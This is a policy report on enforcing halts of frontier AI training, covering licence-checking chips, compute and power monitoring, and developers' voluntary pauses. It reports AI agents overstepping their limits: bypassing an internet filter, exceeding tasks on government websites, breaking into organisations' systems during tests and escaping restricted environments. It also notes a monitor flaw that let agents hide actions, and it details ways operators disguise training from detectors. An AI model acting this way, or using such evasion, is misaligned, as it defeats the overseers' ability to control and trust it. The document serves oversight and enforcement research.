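A simple offline licence switches a whole chip on or off, so refusing one would stop a hospital's model as well as a dangerous training run. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are a more selective design. An early proposal, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), suggested that chips could check compliance with many kinds of rule, including a licensing scheme, provided nobody could bypass the check without ruining the chip.

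*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can examine everything going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could also blow fuses that permanently disable the chip.

The second processor could require an "operating licence" for particular kinds of work, such as very large training runs. A developer might get a licence after passing an audit and lose it if the authority declined to renew it. Other work could continue without a licence under baseline rules, which would always allow small clusters and specific programs that an authority had signed as safe. Petrie and colleagues compare these rules to a bill of rights, because they limit what the authority can take away. But the rules are hard to correct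 later, because an owner who benefits from a loophole has no reason to install the update that closes it.

For a halt on training, this design would work better than a complete shutdown. When Halden claimed that its busy chips were now serving an older product, nobody could check. With flexHEGs, the chips could keep running that product if an authority had approved it, but further training would stop when the licence ran out. However, the processor needs to reliably recognise a training run that someone has disguised or divided among many machines.

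### Old chips and tampering

The AI chips already in data centres don't check for a regulator's licence, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that their number grows while licence-checking technology is still in development. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware version could reach existing chips within a year, since Nvidia's H100 appeared to have the necessary security features, and that a sturdier hardware version would take two to four years. In 2026, Ansari cited another estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for the new chips to spread widely. If chip makers started in late 2026, the new chips would be widespread in 2032 at the earliest. Until then, a developer could move its checkpoint to older chips, so an enforcing body would still have to find those chips.

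Nobody has yet shown that the mechanism would withstand attack by a determined owner. Chip security usually protects an owner's secrets from outsiders, but here the likely attacker is the owner, who has physical access to the chip. O'Gara and colleagues note that few people have tested existing protections on high-performance AI chips, and that the microscopes and ion beams used in physical attacks are getting cheaper. Protective enclosures can also raise false alarms, and even a low rate would be a nuisance in a cluster of thousands of chips.

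Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small security circuits across each chip. Each would control some essential function and check for a licence separately, so an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the functions they control. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up under 1 percent of an H100. The design is promising, but Ansari found no working prototype of any hardware like this. Ansari argues that a regulator could accept chips that reveal tampering to an inspector, even if they can't prevent it. That would help against a company that fears being caught, but an openly defiant government could ignore the inspector.

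### Who holds the signing key

Whoever holds the key that signs licences can disable any chip by letting its licence lapse, including chips owned by a political opponent or another country. Ansari thinks many states would reject remote disablement for this reason, and that the political obstacle is greater than the technical one. A thief who copied the key could issue unlimited licences. In Petrie's 2025 design, the matching public key is part of the chip's circuitry, so a regulator could not replace a stolen key on chips already sold. If someone destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would eventually stop for good. Petrie recommends backups in several places and separate keys for different batches of chips.

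Several authorities could also share the power to sign. In his 2024 paper, Petrie suggested requiring signatures from, for example, two-thirds of the approved regulators. Petrie and colleagues describe versions in which all or most of a group of governments must sign, or any one of them is enough. The number of signatures needed for a renewal determines who can cause a halt.

| Signatures needed, out of three authorities | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Stolen keys needed to forge a licence |
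|---|---|---|
| One | Three | One |
| Two | Two | Two |
| Three | One | Three |

Requiring every authority's signature on a licence gives the best protection against forgery, but it lets any one authority shut down everyone's chips by withholding its signature. Unfounded halts become more likely, as they do when either of two bodies can order a halt. Requiring two signatures out of three is a sensible compromise, because no single authority can impose a halt and no single stolen key can defeat one.

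When the key is shared, an authority that is slow to answer also has the same effect as one that refuses. Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative, the lowest of his four levels of readiness, because no prototype exists and nobody has settled who would sign or what should happen if a signatory doesn't reply. Each regulator would also need the technical evidence to decide independently. If two of them copied the third, the extra signatures would protect the key from theft but not developers from a bad decision.

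### What regulators could use in 2026

Ansari judges that export controls, data centre inspections, reports on large training runs and refusal of service by cloud companies are usable now, but that chips that enforce a licence still need research and development. Al Ramiah and colleagues are more optimistic about firmware, which they call easy to introduce, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. A firmware licence might therefore be good enough for cooperative companies that fear an accidental breach, but much less useful against a company that intends to disobey.

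Governments could speed up work on chip security features by rewarding it. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, proposes that the Commerce Department define a set of these features and promise to exempt chips that have them from new export restrictions. Chip makers would then have a commercial reason to develop the features before any law required them.

A legislature could get much of the benefit from an ordinary licensing law for cloud companies. The law could forbid them to run a training job above a certain size without a current licence number, and require their software to save a checkpoint and end the job when the licence expires. Halden's cloud company, Norvik, would then have broken the law by keeping the job running, so it would have had no reason to wait for a judge. This approach needs no new chips, but it does need monitoring that can detect a large training run disguised by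 a customer. It would also do little about a developer that owns its data centres.

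## Monitoring computing power to check that a halt is obeyed

A cloud company can't refuse a training run it doesn't recognise. Like an inspector checking a halt, it has to work out from the outside what thousands of chips are computing. The largest runs are the easiest to notice because of the chips and electricity they need, but they also leave the least time to act.

### How big a large run is

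On chips as fast as Halden's, which sustain 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, a run at the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP needs

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds ≈ 2.9 million chip-days,

where a chip-day is one chip working for one day. On 100,000 chips, the run takes 29 days. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the data centre draws about 140 megawatts the whole time. Ansari cites an estimate that training BLOOM, an older language model, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. This run would use more than 900 times as much.

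The 100,000 chips complete about 3.5 percent of the run each day. If a halt order takes ten days to carry out, about a third of the training will happen during the delay, and an order served after day 19 will take effect only once the run has finished.

| Chips | Power | Length of the run | Share completed during a ten-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 22 MW | 181 days | 6% |
| 50,000 | 70 MW | 58 days | 17% |
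| 100,000 | 140 MW | 29 days | 35% |
| 200,000 | 280 MW | 14 days | 69% |

### Sources of evidence

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write that an inspector of large-scale computing has to establish both that known data centres do only what their owners have declared and that nobody has hidden others. Records of chip sales help mainly to detect hidden sites, while most other evidence concerns known ones.

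Ansari's 2026 taxonomy rates the readiness of 20 hardware mechanisms. "Near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering work but no basic research.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and locations | Chip makers, customs, a registry | Where a large run could take place | Trade data usable now, registry and software location checks near-term |
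| Cloud customer records | Cloud company | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Billing data usable now, identity checks near-term |
| Electricity use | Supplier, site owner, or an inspector with a meter | That a large load is running, and perhaps that it is training | Total use now, recognising AI work near-term |
| Network traffic | Site operator, or an inspector with a tap | Which chips are working together | Not rated as a source of evidence |
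| On-site inspection | Inspectors | Which machines are present and switched on | Usable now |
| Developer logs | Developer | That a declared run went as described | Logs that prove this to an outsider still need research |
| Measurements on the chip | Whoever controls the machine's software | What kind of work the chip is doing | Usable now if the operator cooperates, tamper-resistant meters still need research |

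Sales records are a good starting point because relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing capacity (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). Smuggled chips may leave no such records. A chip could also help prove its location by answering a coded message from a nearby server. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within two milliseconds came from at most 300 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check would reveal that a chip had moved abroad, but not what it was computing.

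Cloud companies already count chip-hours to bill for them. Ansari describes a proposal for them to keep a running total for each customer and issue a warning when it reaches set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code. At the speed assumed here, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is about 69 million chip-hours, so a warning at half the threshold would come after two weeks on 100,000 chips. A customer that spreads its work over several companies would trigger the warning only if those companies pooled their totals.

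Total electricity use shows that machines are busy, but a climate simulation can draw as much power as a training run, and so can serving the older product, which is what Halden claimed to be doing.

Network taps would copy the data passing between chips so that an inspector could compare it with the declared work. Baker and colleagues think taps could be fitted to existing chips, but suitable devices and ways of analysing the data still need to be developed. Traffic inside a single server is weaker evidence of whether chips are being used for training or inference, because both benefit from splitting work among neighbouring chips (Scher and Thiergart, 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*).

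Inspectors can visit a site now, and could stay there if the law allowed it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the precedent of American slaughterhouses, which may not operate unless government inspectors are present. Inspectors can check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If a tenth of the chips in a hall are secretly training, a sample of 30 has a 96 percent chance of including at least one of them. If only one in a hundred is, the sample has to be about 300 for a similar chance. Inspectors can also interview staff, and whistleblowers may come forward. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblowing relatively simple to introduce, but are unsure how well they work, since that depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

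A developer's logs record which jobs ran, on what data and with which checkpoints, but they are easy to falsify unless something ties them to the actual computation. In one method Ansari describes, the chips regularly record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. An inspector can later repeat a short stretch of the training on a computer that both sides trust and see whether the fingerprints match. Even without this replay, the fingerprint of the last checkpoint can help an inspector check a halt. If a stored copy still matches it a month later, nobody has trained that copy further, though someone may have trained another.

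Logs are more informative when an inspector compares them with other evidence. A site with 100,000 busy chips provides 2.4 million chip-hours a day. If the logs account for only 2.1 million, the missing 300,000 equal 12,500 chips running all day. The comparison can only be approximate, because some chip time is wasted and an operator can exaggerate how much.

### Telling training from permitted work

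During inference, a chip only passes data forward through the model. During training, it also works backwards through the model to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. When thousands of chips train a model together, they usually have to stop after each step to exchange results. These differences affect how much power a chip draws and when, so an inspector may be able to recognise training without seeing the data or the weights.

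Nvidia's chips already report nine basic readings, including power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier. On kinds of disguise that were new to it, the classifier was right 92 percent of the time on average, but only 43 percent in the hardest case. About 3 percent of harmless runs set off a false alarm. At that rate, 10,000 permitted jobs would set off about 300.

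Whoever operates the machine controls the software that collects these readings. A cloud company can therefore trust the readings from chips its customers use, but a developer that owns its data centre could send a regulator invented figures. Rahman and Tajdari say that in that case their method would need a secure hardware feature to prevent the owner from switching off or altering the readings.

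An inspector can avoid this problem with a separate instrument. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. It also detected three of four disguises at least 99 percent of the time without prior examples of them. It detected the fourth only 48 to 88 percent of the time, but adding a rule based on the brief dip in power when a model updates its weights raised that to at least 98 percent.

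The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, which would stretch the 29-day run to between 40 and 94 days. An enforcing body would therefore have more time even if a disguise worked. The probe requires access to the hardware, and Gargiulo and Kulp think the authority would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

Both classifiers learned from examples of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes a monitor that records the work an operator has declared and flags anything that looks different. On a single H200, it detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, probes on 100,000 chips would raise more than 270,000 false alarms a day. A real training run would set off thousands of probes at once, so an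 inspector could wait until many raised alarms together, but Kimpson tested only one chip.

Kimpson's method depends on an accurate recording of the permitted work. When he left idle time out of the recording, the monitor raised alarms almost constantly while the chip was idle, so the mistake was obvious. When training made up about 5 percent of the recordings used to set the alarm level, the monitor completely missed one form of hidden training and gave no sign of the problem. Inspectors should therefore control the machines during the recording.

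A single meter for the whole building would be much cheaper. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rise and fall in power, roughly once a second, as chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. The rhythm drifts as parts of the cluster slow down or heat up, so their program tracks it over time instead of looking for one fixed frequency. In simulations, it found at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so ordinary billing meters, which typically record use every 15 minutes or every hour, would miss the pattern.

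Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways to disguise training runs, and only large variations in the amount of work per step hid many of them. The best version went undetected in 73 percent of five-minute periods, but a full day of readings still exposed 87 percent of the runs. In a small experiment, training an equally good model with this disguise took 93 percent more computation, which would lengthen a 29-day run to 56 days.

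Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often power-based detection raises false alarms. The simulations now provide a first estimate, but nobody has tested the method at a real data centre. Some permitted work, such as processing a large batch of documents, can produce a power rhythm similar to that of training. Batteries between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the training rhythm, and an operator might install them for the sake of the grid. Kimpson and colleagues suggest metering the batteries too, since they would have to charge and discharge in time with the training.

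Even a perfect detector of training could not always identify a violation, because a halt order may allow small experiments or minor adjustments to existing models, which are also training. The policing body would also need to know how much computation each job uses and which model it started from. Scher and Thiergart rate the number of chips in a job as a poor guide, because an operator can divide a large job into several that look harmless.

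### Wording a halt that an inspector can check

An order can make monitoring easier by limiting what the machines can do. The draft treaty would restrict the speed of connections between chips, or between chips and the rest of the data centre, to separate permitted inference from forbidden training. It would require chips to be switched off, under continuous checks, wherever the available methods can't give enough assurance. Scher and Thiergart describe a more selective restriction. If one group of chips holds the early layers of a model and another holds the later ones, the network could let data flow only forwards. Inference would still work, but ordinary training would fail because it has to send corrections back. This restriction would probably need custom network equipment, and Scher and Thiergart are unsure how easily an operator could get around it.

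For Halden, whose run had 17 days left on 16,000 chips, the inspectorate could write:

- Halden lists the serial number of every chip that stays on and the model it serves. Norvik switches off the rest.
- The remaining chips work in groups of no more than 64, with no fast connection between groups.
- Halden's experiments use no more than 1,000 chip-days a month in total. It declares each one in advance, and none starts from a checkpoint of the halted run.
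- The inspectorate's own meter stays on the hall's power supply. Halden must explain any gap in the readings within an hour.
- If the inspectorate can't establish what a group of chips is doing, Norvik switches that group off until it can.

The unfinished training amounts to 272,000 chip-days, so one group of 64 chips would need more than 11 years to complete it. The monthly allowance for experiments is less than half a percent of those chip-days. An inspector can check most of this by counting chips, inspecting cables and adding up hours. Ansari rates limits on connections outside the chip as near-term, while chips that limit their own connections remain speculative.

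These conditions are strict, and a developer that serves very large models might need bigger groups. The inspectorate could allow them in exchange for closer monitoring. The final condition gives the inspectorate considerable power, so Halden should be able to challenge a shutdown quickly.

### What monitoring and thresholds can miss

Developers can spread training over several sites, so that each site needs fewer chips and may fall below a reporting limit. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, with sites in one case exchanging results only every 38 minutes. Limits on fast connections would therefore do less to prevent training, though it is unclear whether such methods can produce the most advanced models. Barnett suggests capping the total memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the size at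 which monitoring begins, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers. Lowering the size limit would bring more universities and small companies under supervision, and a skilled operator might still hide the transfers from internet providers.

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the low end, a model that takes 29 days to train on 100,000 chips today would take about ten days next year. At the high end, it would take less than 12 hours. Because the range is so wide, any fixed threshold is risky.

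Developers keep using more computation, so a fixed threshold covers more models each year, and researchers cited by Ansari want the EU to raise its limit from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Others point out that some models far below the limits are dangerous, but that lowering the limits enough to include them would disrupt a lot of harmless work. A threshold therefore works best for deciding whom to monitor, and capability tests are a better basis for deciding whether to halt a model.

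An order against a particular run depends less on thresholds, since the authority already knows which run it wants to stop. Progress in algorithms still matters if the halt is long, because it reduces the computation needed to repeat the run elsewhere. During a 45-day provisional halt under the FRONTIER Act, that amount would fall by about 13 percent at the slower rate and 40 percent at the faster one. Barnett would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable, and suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly. He acknowledges that this would be hard to enforce. It would also interfere with scientific freedom far more than metering power cables.

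Further training of an existing model is harder to notice than a new run because, according to Ansari, it typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation. For the run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, that would be less than seven hours on the full cluster, or 29 days on 1,000 chips. A finished model can also be dangerous without further training, and Barnett notes that a model trained on 100,000 chips may run on only a few. Checks that chips run only approved models would then have to cover small clusters, which might be too difficult, so he considers it far easier to prevent the training.

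Controlling a model's weights also helps. The leading openly available models each take up about a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in under 15 minutes. An authority that wants to keep a halted model in one place must therefore restrict outgoing traffic before serving the order.

### Passing the evidence to those who act on it

The people who monitor computing power may work for the ordering body, a cloud company or an independent auditor. The ordering body needs to know whether the developer has broken the order. A court also needs to know how reliable the monitoring method is, since American judges consider a method's known error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. Police or court officers mainly need a list of machines and the name of someone who can stop them.

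One report can serve all three if it contains:

- the condition that the developer appears to have broken, and the time;
- the building, hall, account and serial numbers involved;
- the readings, who owned the instrument and who has handled the data since;
- the method's rate of false alarms and missed violations;
- the developer's explanation and any innocent cause that the monitor hasn't ruled out;
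- the steps that would stop the activity, and what else they would affect.

The monitor should sign the report and record a digital fingerprint of the raw data, so that a court can tell if anyone has changed either. It should also report regularly when nothing is wrong, because otherwise silence from a broken meter looks like compliance. It should not have to wait for the company to confirm that the company has obeyed, as CISA would under the AI Kill Switch Act.

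A reasonable timetable would give the ordering body and the cloud company a first alert within an hour and the full report within a day. The ordering body could then take another day to decide whether to call in the enforcing body. In those two days, the 100,000-chip cluster would complete about 7 percent of the run, compared with 35 percent in ten days. The court could save more time by stating in its original order which readings count as a breach, so nobody has to explain the technology to a judge during the emergency.

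A single alarm shouldn't send police to a data centre. Kimpson and colleagues set their day-long test to give a false alarm in about one run in a thousand. If an authority ran it every day on 100 innocent sites, it would get a false alarm about every ten days. An alarm should first lead to a call to the operator and a visit by an inspector, who would check the site using a second method, such as a probe on randomly chosen chips. If the operator refuses entry, the monitor should report that at once, and the law could treat the refusal as a breach in itself.

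Developers will worry that inspections could expose their secrets. According to Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for this reason. He suggests inspectors could examine only randomly chosen chips or racks, to check whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring. Baker and colleagues propose analysing sensitive data on small computer clusters that both sides have secured, so that the inspector can learn whether the work matches the declaration without taking away the model or its data.

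Electrical measurements can reveal confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of models. But their own classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings. The law could therefore limit how detailed each instrument's readings can be and require the monitor to delete the raw data once the halt and any appeals are over. A cloud company's report could identify the halted customer's account and combine everyone else's use into a single total.

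Baker and colleagues also warn that monitoring can concentrate information and power. When the same equipment can both monitor and disable chips, as with chips that stop working without a licence, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Meters and probes can't switch anything off, so an inspectorate that misreads one still has to convince someone else before a machine stops.

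## Voluntary compliance by AI developers

A meter can show that a halted training run has restarted, but someone with administrator credentials still has to end the job. That person usually works for the developer, whose staff know which jobs belong to which model and where the checkpoints are. A cloud company may also be able to end the job, but it knows less about what a sudden stop would break.

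A willing developer can also act faster than an authority. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that track how the company's advanced models use tools during training and testing. OpenAI wants staff to receive an alert within 30 minutes of the monitors detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this works as described, a dangerous job would stop about an hour after detection, compared with eight days after the order in the invented Halden case.

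In June 2026 Anthropic obeyed a binding order, and later that month OpenAI agreed to a government request. Over the summer both companies paused some of their work on their own initiative. A company that pauses this way also chooses what to leave running and when to start again.

### The GPT-5.6 delay

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (25 June 2026) reported that the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. The offices cited security concerns and were still building a framework for testing new models. According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

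OpenAI agreed and began with a preview for around 20 organisations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. It released the model broadly on 9 July, about two weeks later. The request concerned only the release, so OpenAI could keep training the model and using it internally. The company said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that it had shared the participants' names with the government. No one is reported to have checked that only those organisations had access.

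OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, and legally it was, since Executive Order 14409 gives officials no power to block a release. Perez attributes the government's leverage to a voluntary agreement from August 2024, under which OpenAI worked with the federal testing body now called CAISI. He also says the company complied under protest.

But the request came less than two weeks after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic, whose Fable 5 model was still offline. OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff that a limited preview was the best way to reach a wide release as soon as possible, according to The Information. OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. The delay is therefore weak evidence of how developers would respond to a government that could not back its request with an order.

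A request also leaves less of a record than an order. Nobody has to state a legal basis or the conditions for ending it, and a court has little to review. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues) reports that policy analysts have warned that officials could use the executive order's voluntary reviews against companies that fall out of favour.

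### Pauses the companies chose

| Pause | What preceded it | What stopped | How long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face, and signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking ability | Some training of the latest models meant for release | Two weeks, and longer for the largest planned run | Smaller training runs, tests and customer products |
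| OpenAI, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training, testing and tool use by the most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Work on less capable models, and security tests using agents |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | The public release planned for October | No new date reported | Anything short of public release |
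| Anthropic, summer | Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during tests | Outside hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Lower-risk training |

OpenAI's August pause covered reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI had already stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then reviewed these jobs one at a time and let some resume under new controls. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. That run restarted on 28 August, according to a later OpenAI post, *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune reported at the time that work on customer products continued, so customers probably noticed little.

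OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, was partly responsible. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, meaning that the model might plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The policy requires safeguards during the development of such a model, whether or not the company plans to release it. An internal group recommends the safeguards, but OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice, and only a committee of the company's board oversees those leaders.

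OpenAI's September pause began after an agent in a training run got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Other reports, including one by The Insider, a Russian outlet relaying Reuters, linked it to the discovery that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports.

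OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. An outsider relying on the company's announcements would have believed for three weeks that the pause was still in place. During an ordered halt, a similar delay in disclosure could hide a violation.

OpenAI also made an exception to the pause that an authority might not have allowed. It tested its defences by having teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some reached the live internet. The tests were probably worth the risk, because they exposed flaws that the company then fixed. But whoever orders a halt should specify whether such tests may continue, because they involve the activity that caused the pause.

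OpenAI's August statement mentions no outside check that the work had stopped, and there is no report of one for the other pauses. Two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, did examine OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot review earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Those weaknesses would also have affected any authority that relied on OpenAI's monitors to police a halt.

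OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), is easier to observe than Anthropic's pause of higher-risk training environments, since customers would know if the model were on sale. Anthropic described its pause in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A training environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks. An outsider can hardly tell from power use or chip counts whether a developer has stopped using the higher-risk environments, because the same chips can keep training the model in others.

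### Why a promise to pause is fragile

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic did not need a regulator's consent to change the policy.

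A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops and a careless one doesn't, the careless one may build the dangerous model first. But if every developer adopted the same rule, only a company well ahead of the rest would ever pause. None would pause when several were close together, which is when each has the strongest reason to cut corners.

The direct cost of a pause is modest for a large company. At the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 11 days would cost about $79 million, less than half a day's revenue for a company earning $65 billion a year. Falling behind competitors can matter more, because in those 11 days a rival with the same number of chips could complete 38 percent of a training run at the FRONTIER Act's threshold. OpenAI limited this loss by continuing smaller runs, and its *Pacing our model development* says of the slowdown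 that "the point is not to stop progress".

President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord has no legal force, and a company can comply with all of its terms and still refuse to stop a training run, so it did not replace the promise Anthropic had dropped. It has had some effect, since OpenAI cited it when it admitted outside assessors in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

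### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September, before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026), they would have desks, badges, company laptops and permissions close to those of the company's own risk staff, and they could publish their findings. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

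Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, but the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and a test of the finished model can't reveal those. The same argument applies to a halt on training, because training takes place before there is a finished model to test.

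Anthropic has so far gone further than OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving METR, a non-profit, "employee-like access". Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

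Evaluators with that access would have a good chance of noticing a forbidden run, since they don't need to know a model's architecture to see that a job is using thousands of chips. The weak point is the limit on what they may pass on. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish, and an enforcing body would need exactly that information. A public report without those details might come too late and contain too little evidence. The evaluators would need a confidential way to contact the authority, and none of the terms reported so far requires them to alert an authority.

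OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. The access is narrower:

- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the company's controls.
- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and plans a separate assessment of its monitors.
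- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's tests of how its models behave after training, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

If OpenAI were under a halt order, a forbidden run could fall outside all four assignments. Staff might warn the assessors, but the terms make those warnings hard to use. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something,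 so readers would at least know what to look into.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge. He is right, judging by the published terms, though the programme is a pilot and OpenAI started it voluntarily.

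Business ties to a developer could also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation work and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An evaluator that stood to lose a large contract would be a poor witness against its client in court.

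### The employees' letter and a joint pause

In July, days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, 1,293 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Perez, the signatories include Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind.

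Signing the letter doesn't commit anyone to report a violation, but it suggests that a developer would find it hard to defy a halt in secret, because a large run needs many people and some of them may object. If 50 employees know of a forbidden run and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 92 percent. Colleagues influence one another, so the true figure could be much lower. The chance would rise if the law gave employees a protected way to contact the enforcing body without going through their employer or an assessor bound by its rules.

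Amodei also wants companies to be able to coordinate, but under competition law, rivals that agree to hold back products can look like a cartel. Constantin reports that he asked the US government to mediate talks between companies or to permit them narrowly. An antitrust waiver would remove the excuse that a joint pause is illegal, but it would not oblige anyone to join or stay in. If five developers each had an independent 90 percent chance of keeping a promise to pause, the chance that all five kept it would be 59 percent. In practice, if one company left, others would probably follow.

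A joint pause could make cheating easier to detect if the companies agreed to show each other evidence of what their chips were doing. Rivals understand the technology and have a strong incentive to report a competitor that keeps training, but they also have an incentive to make false accusations, so an independent body would have to check their claims. Any antitrust waiver for the pause would have to be narrow, since companies could otherwise use talks about safety to delay a newcomer or keep prices high. A government-ordered halt doesn't depend on such a waiver, because each company is obeying the government rather than an agreement with its rivals.

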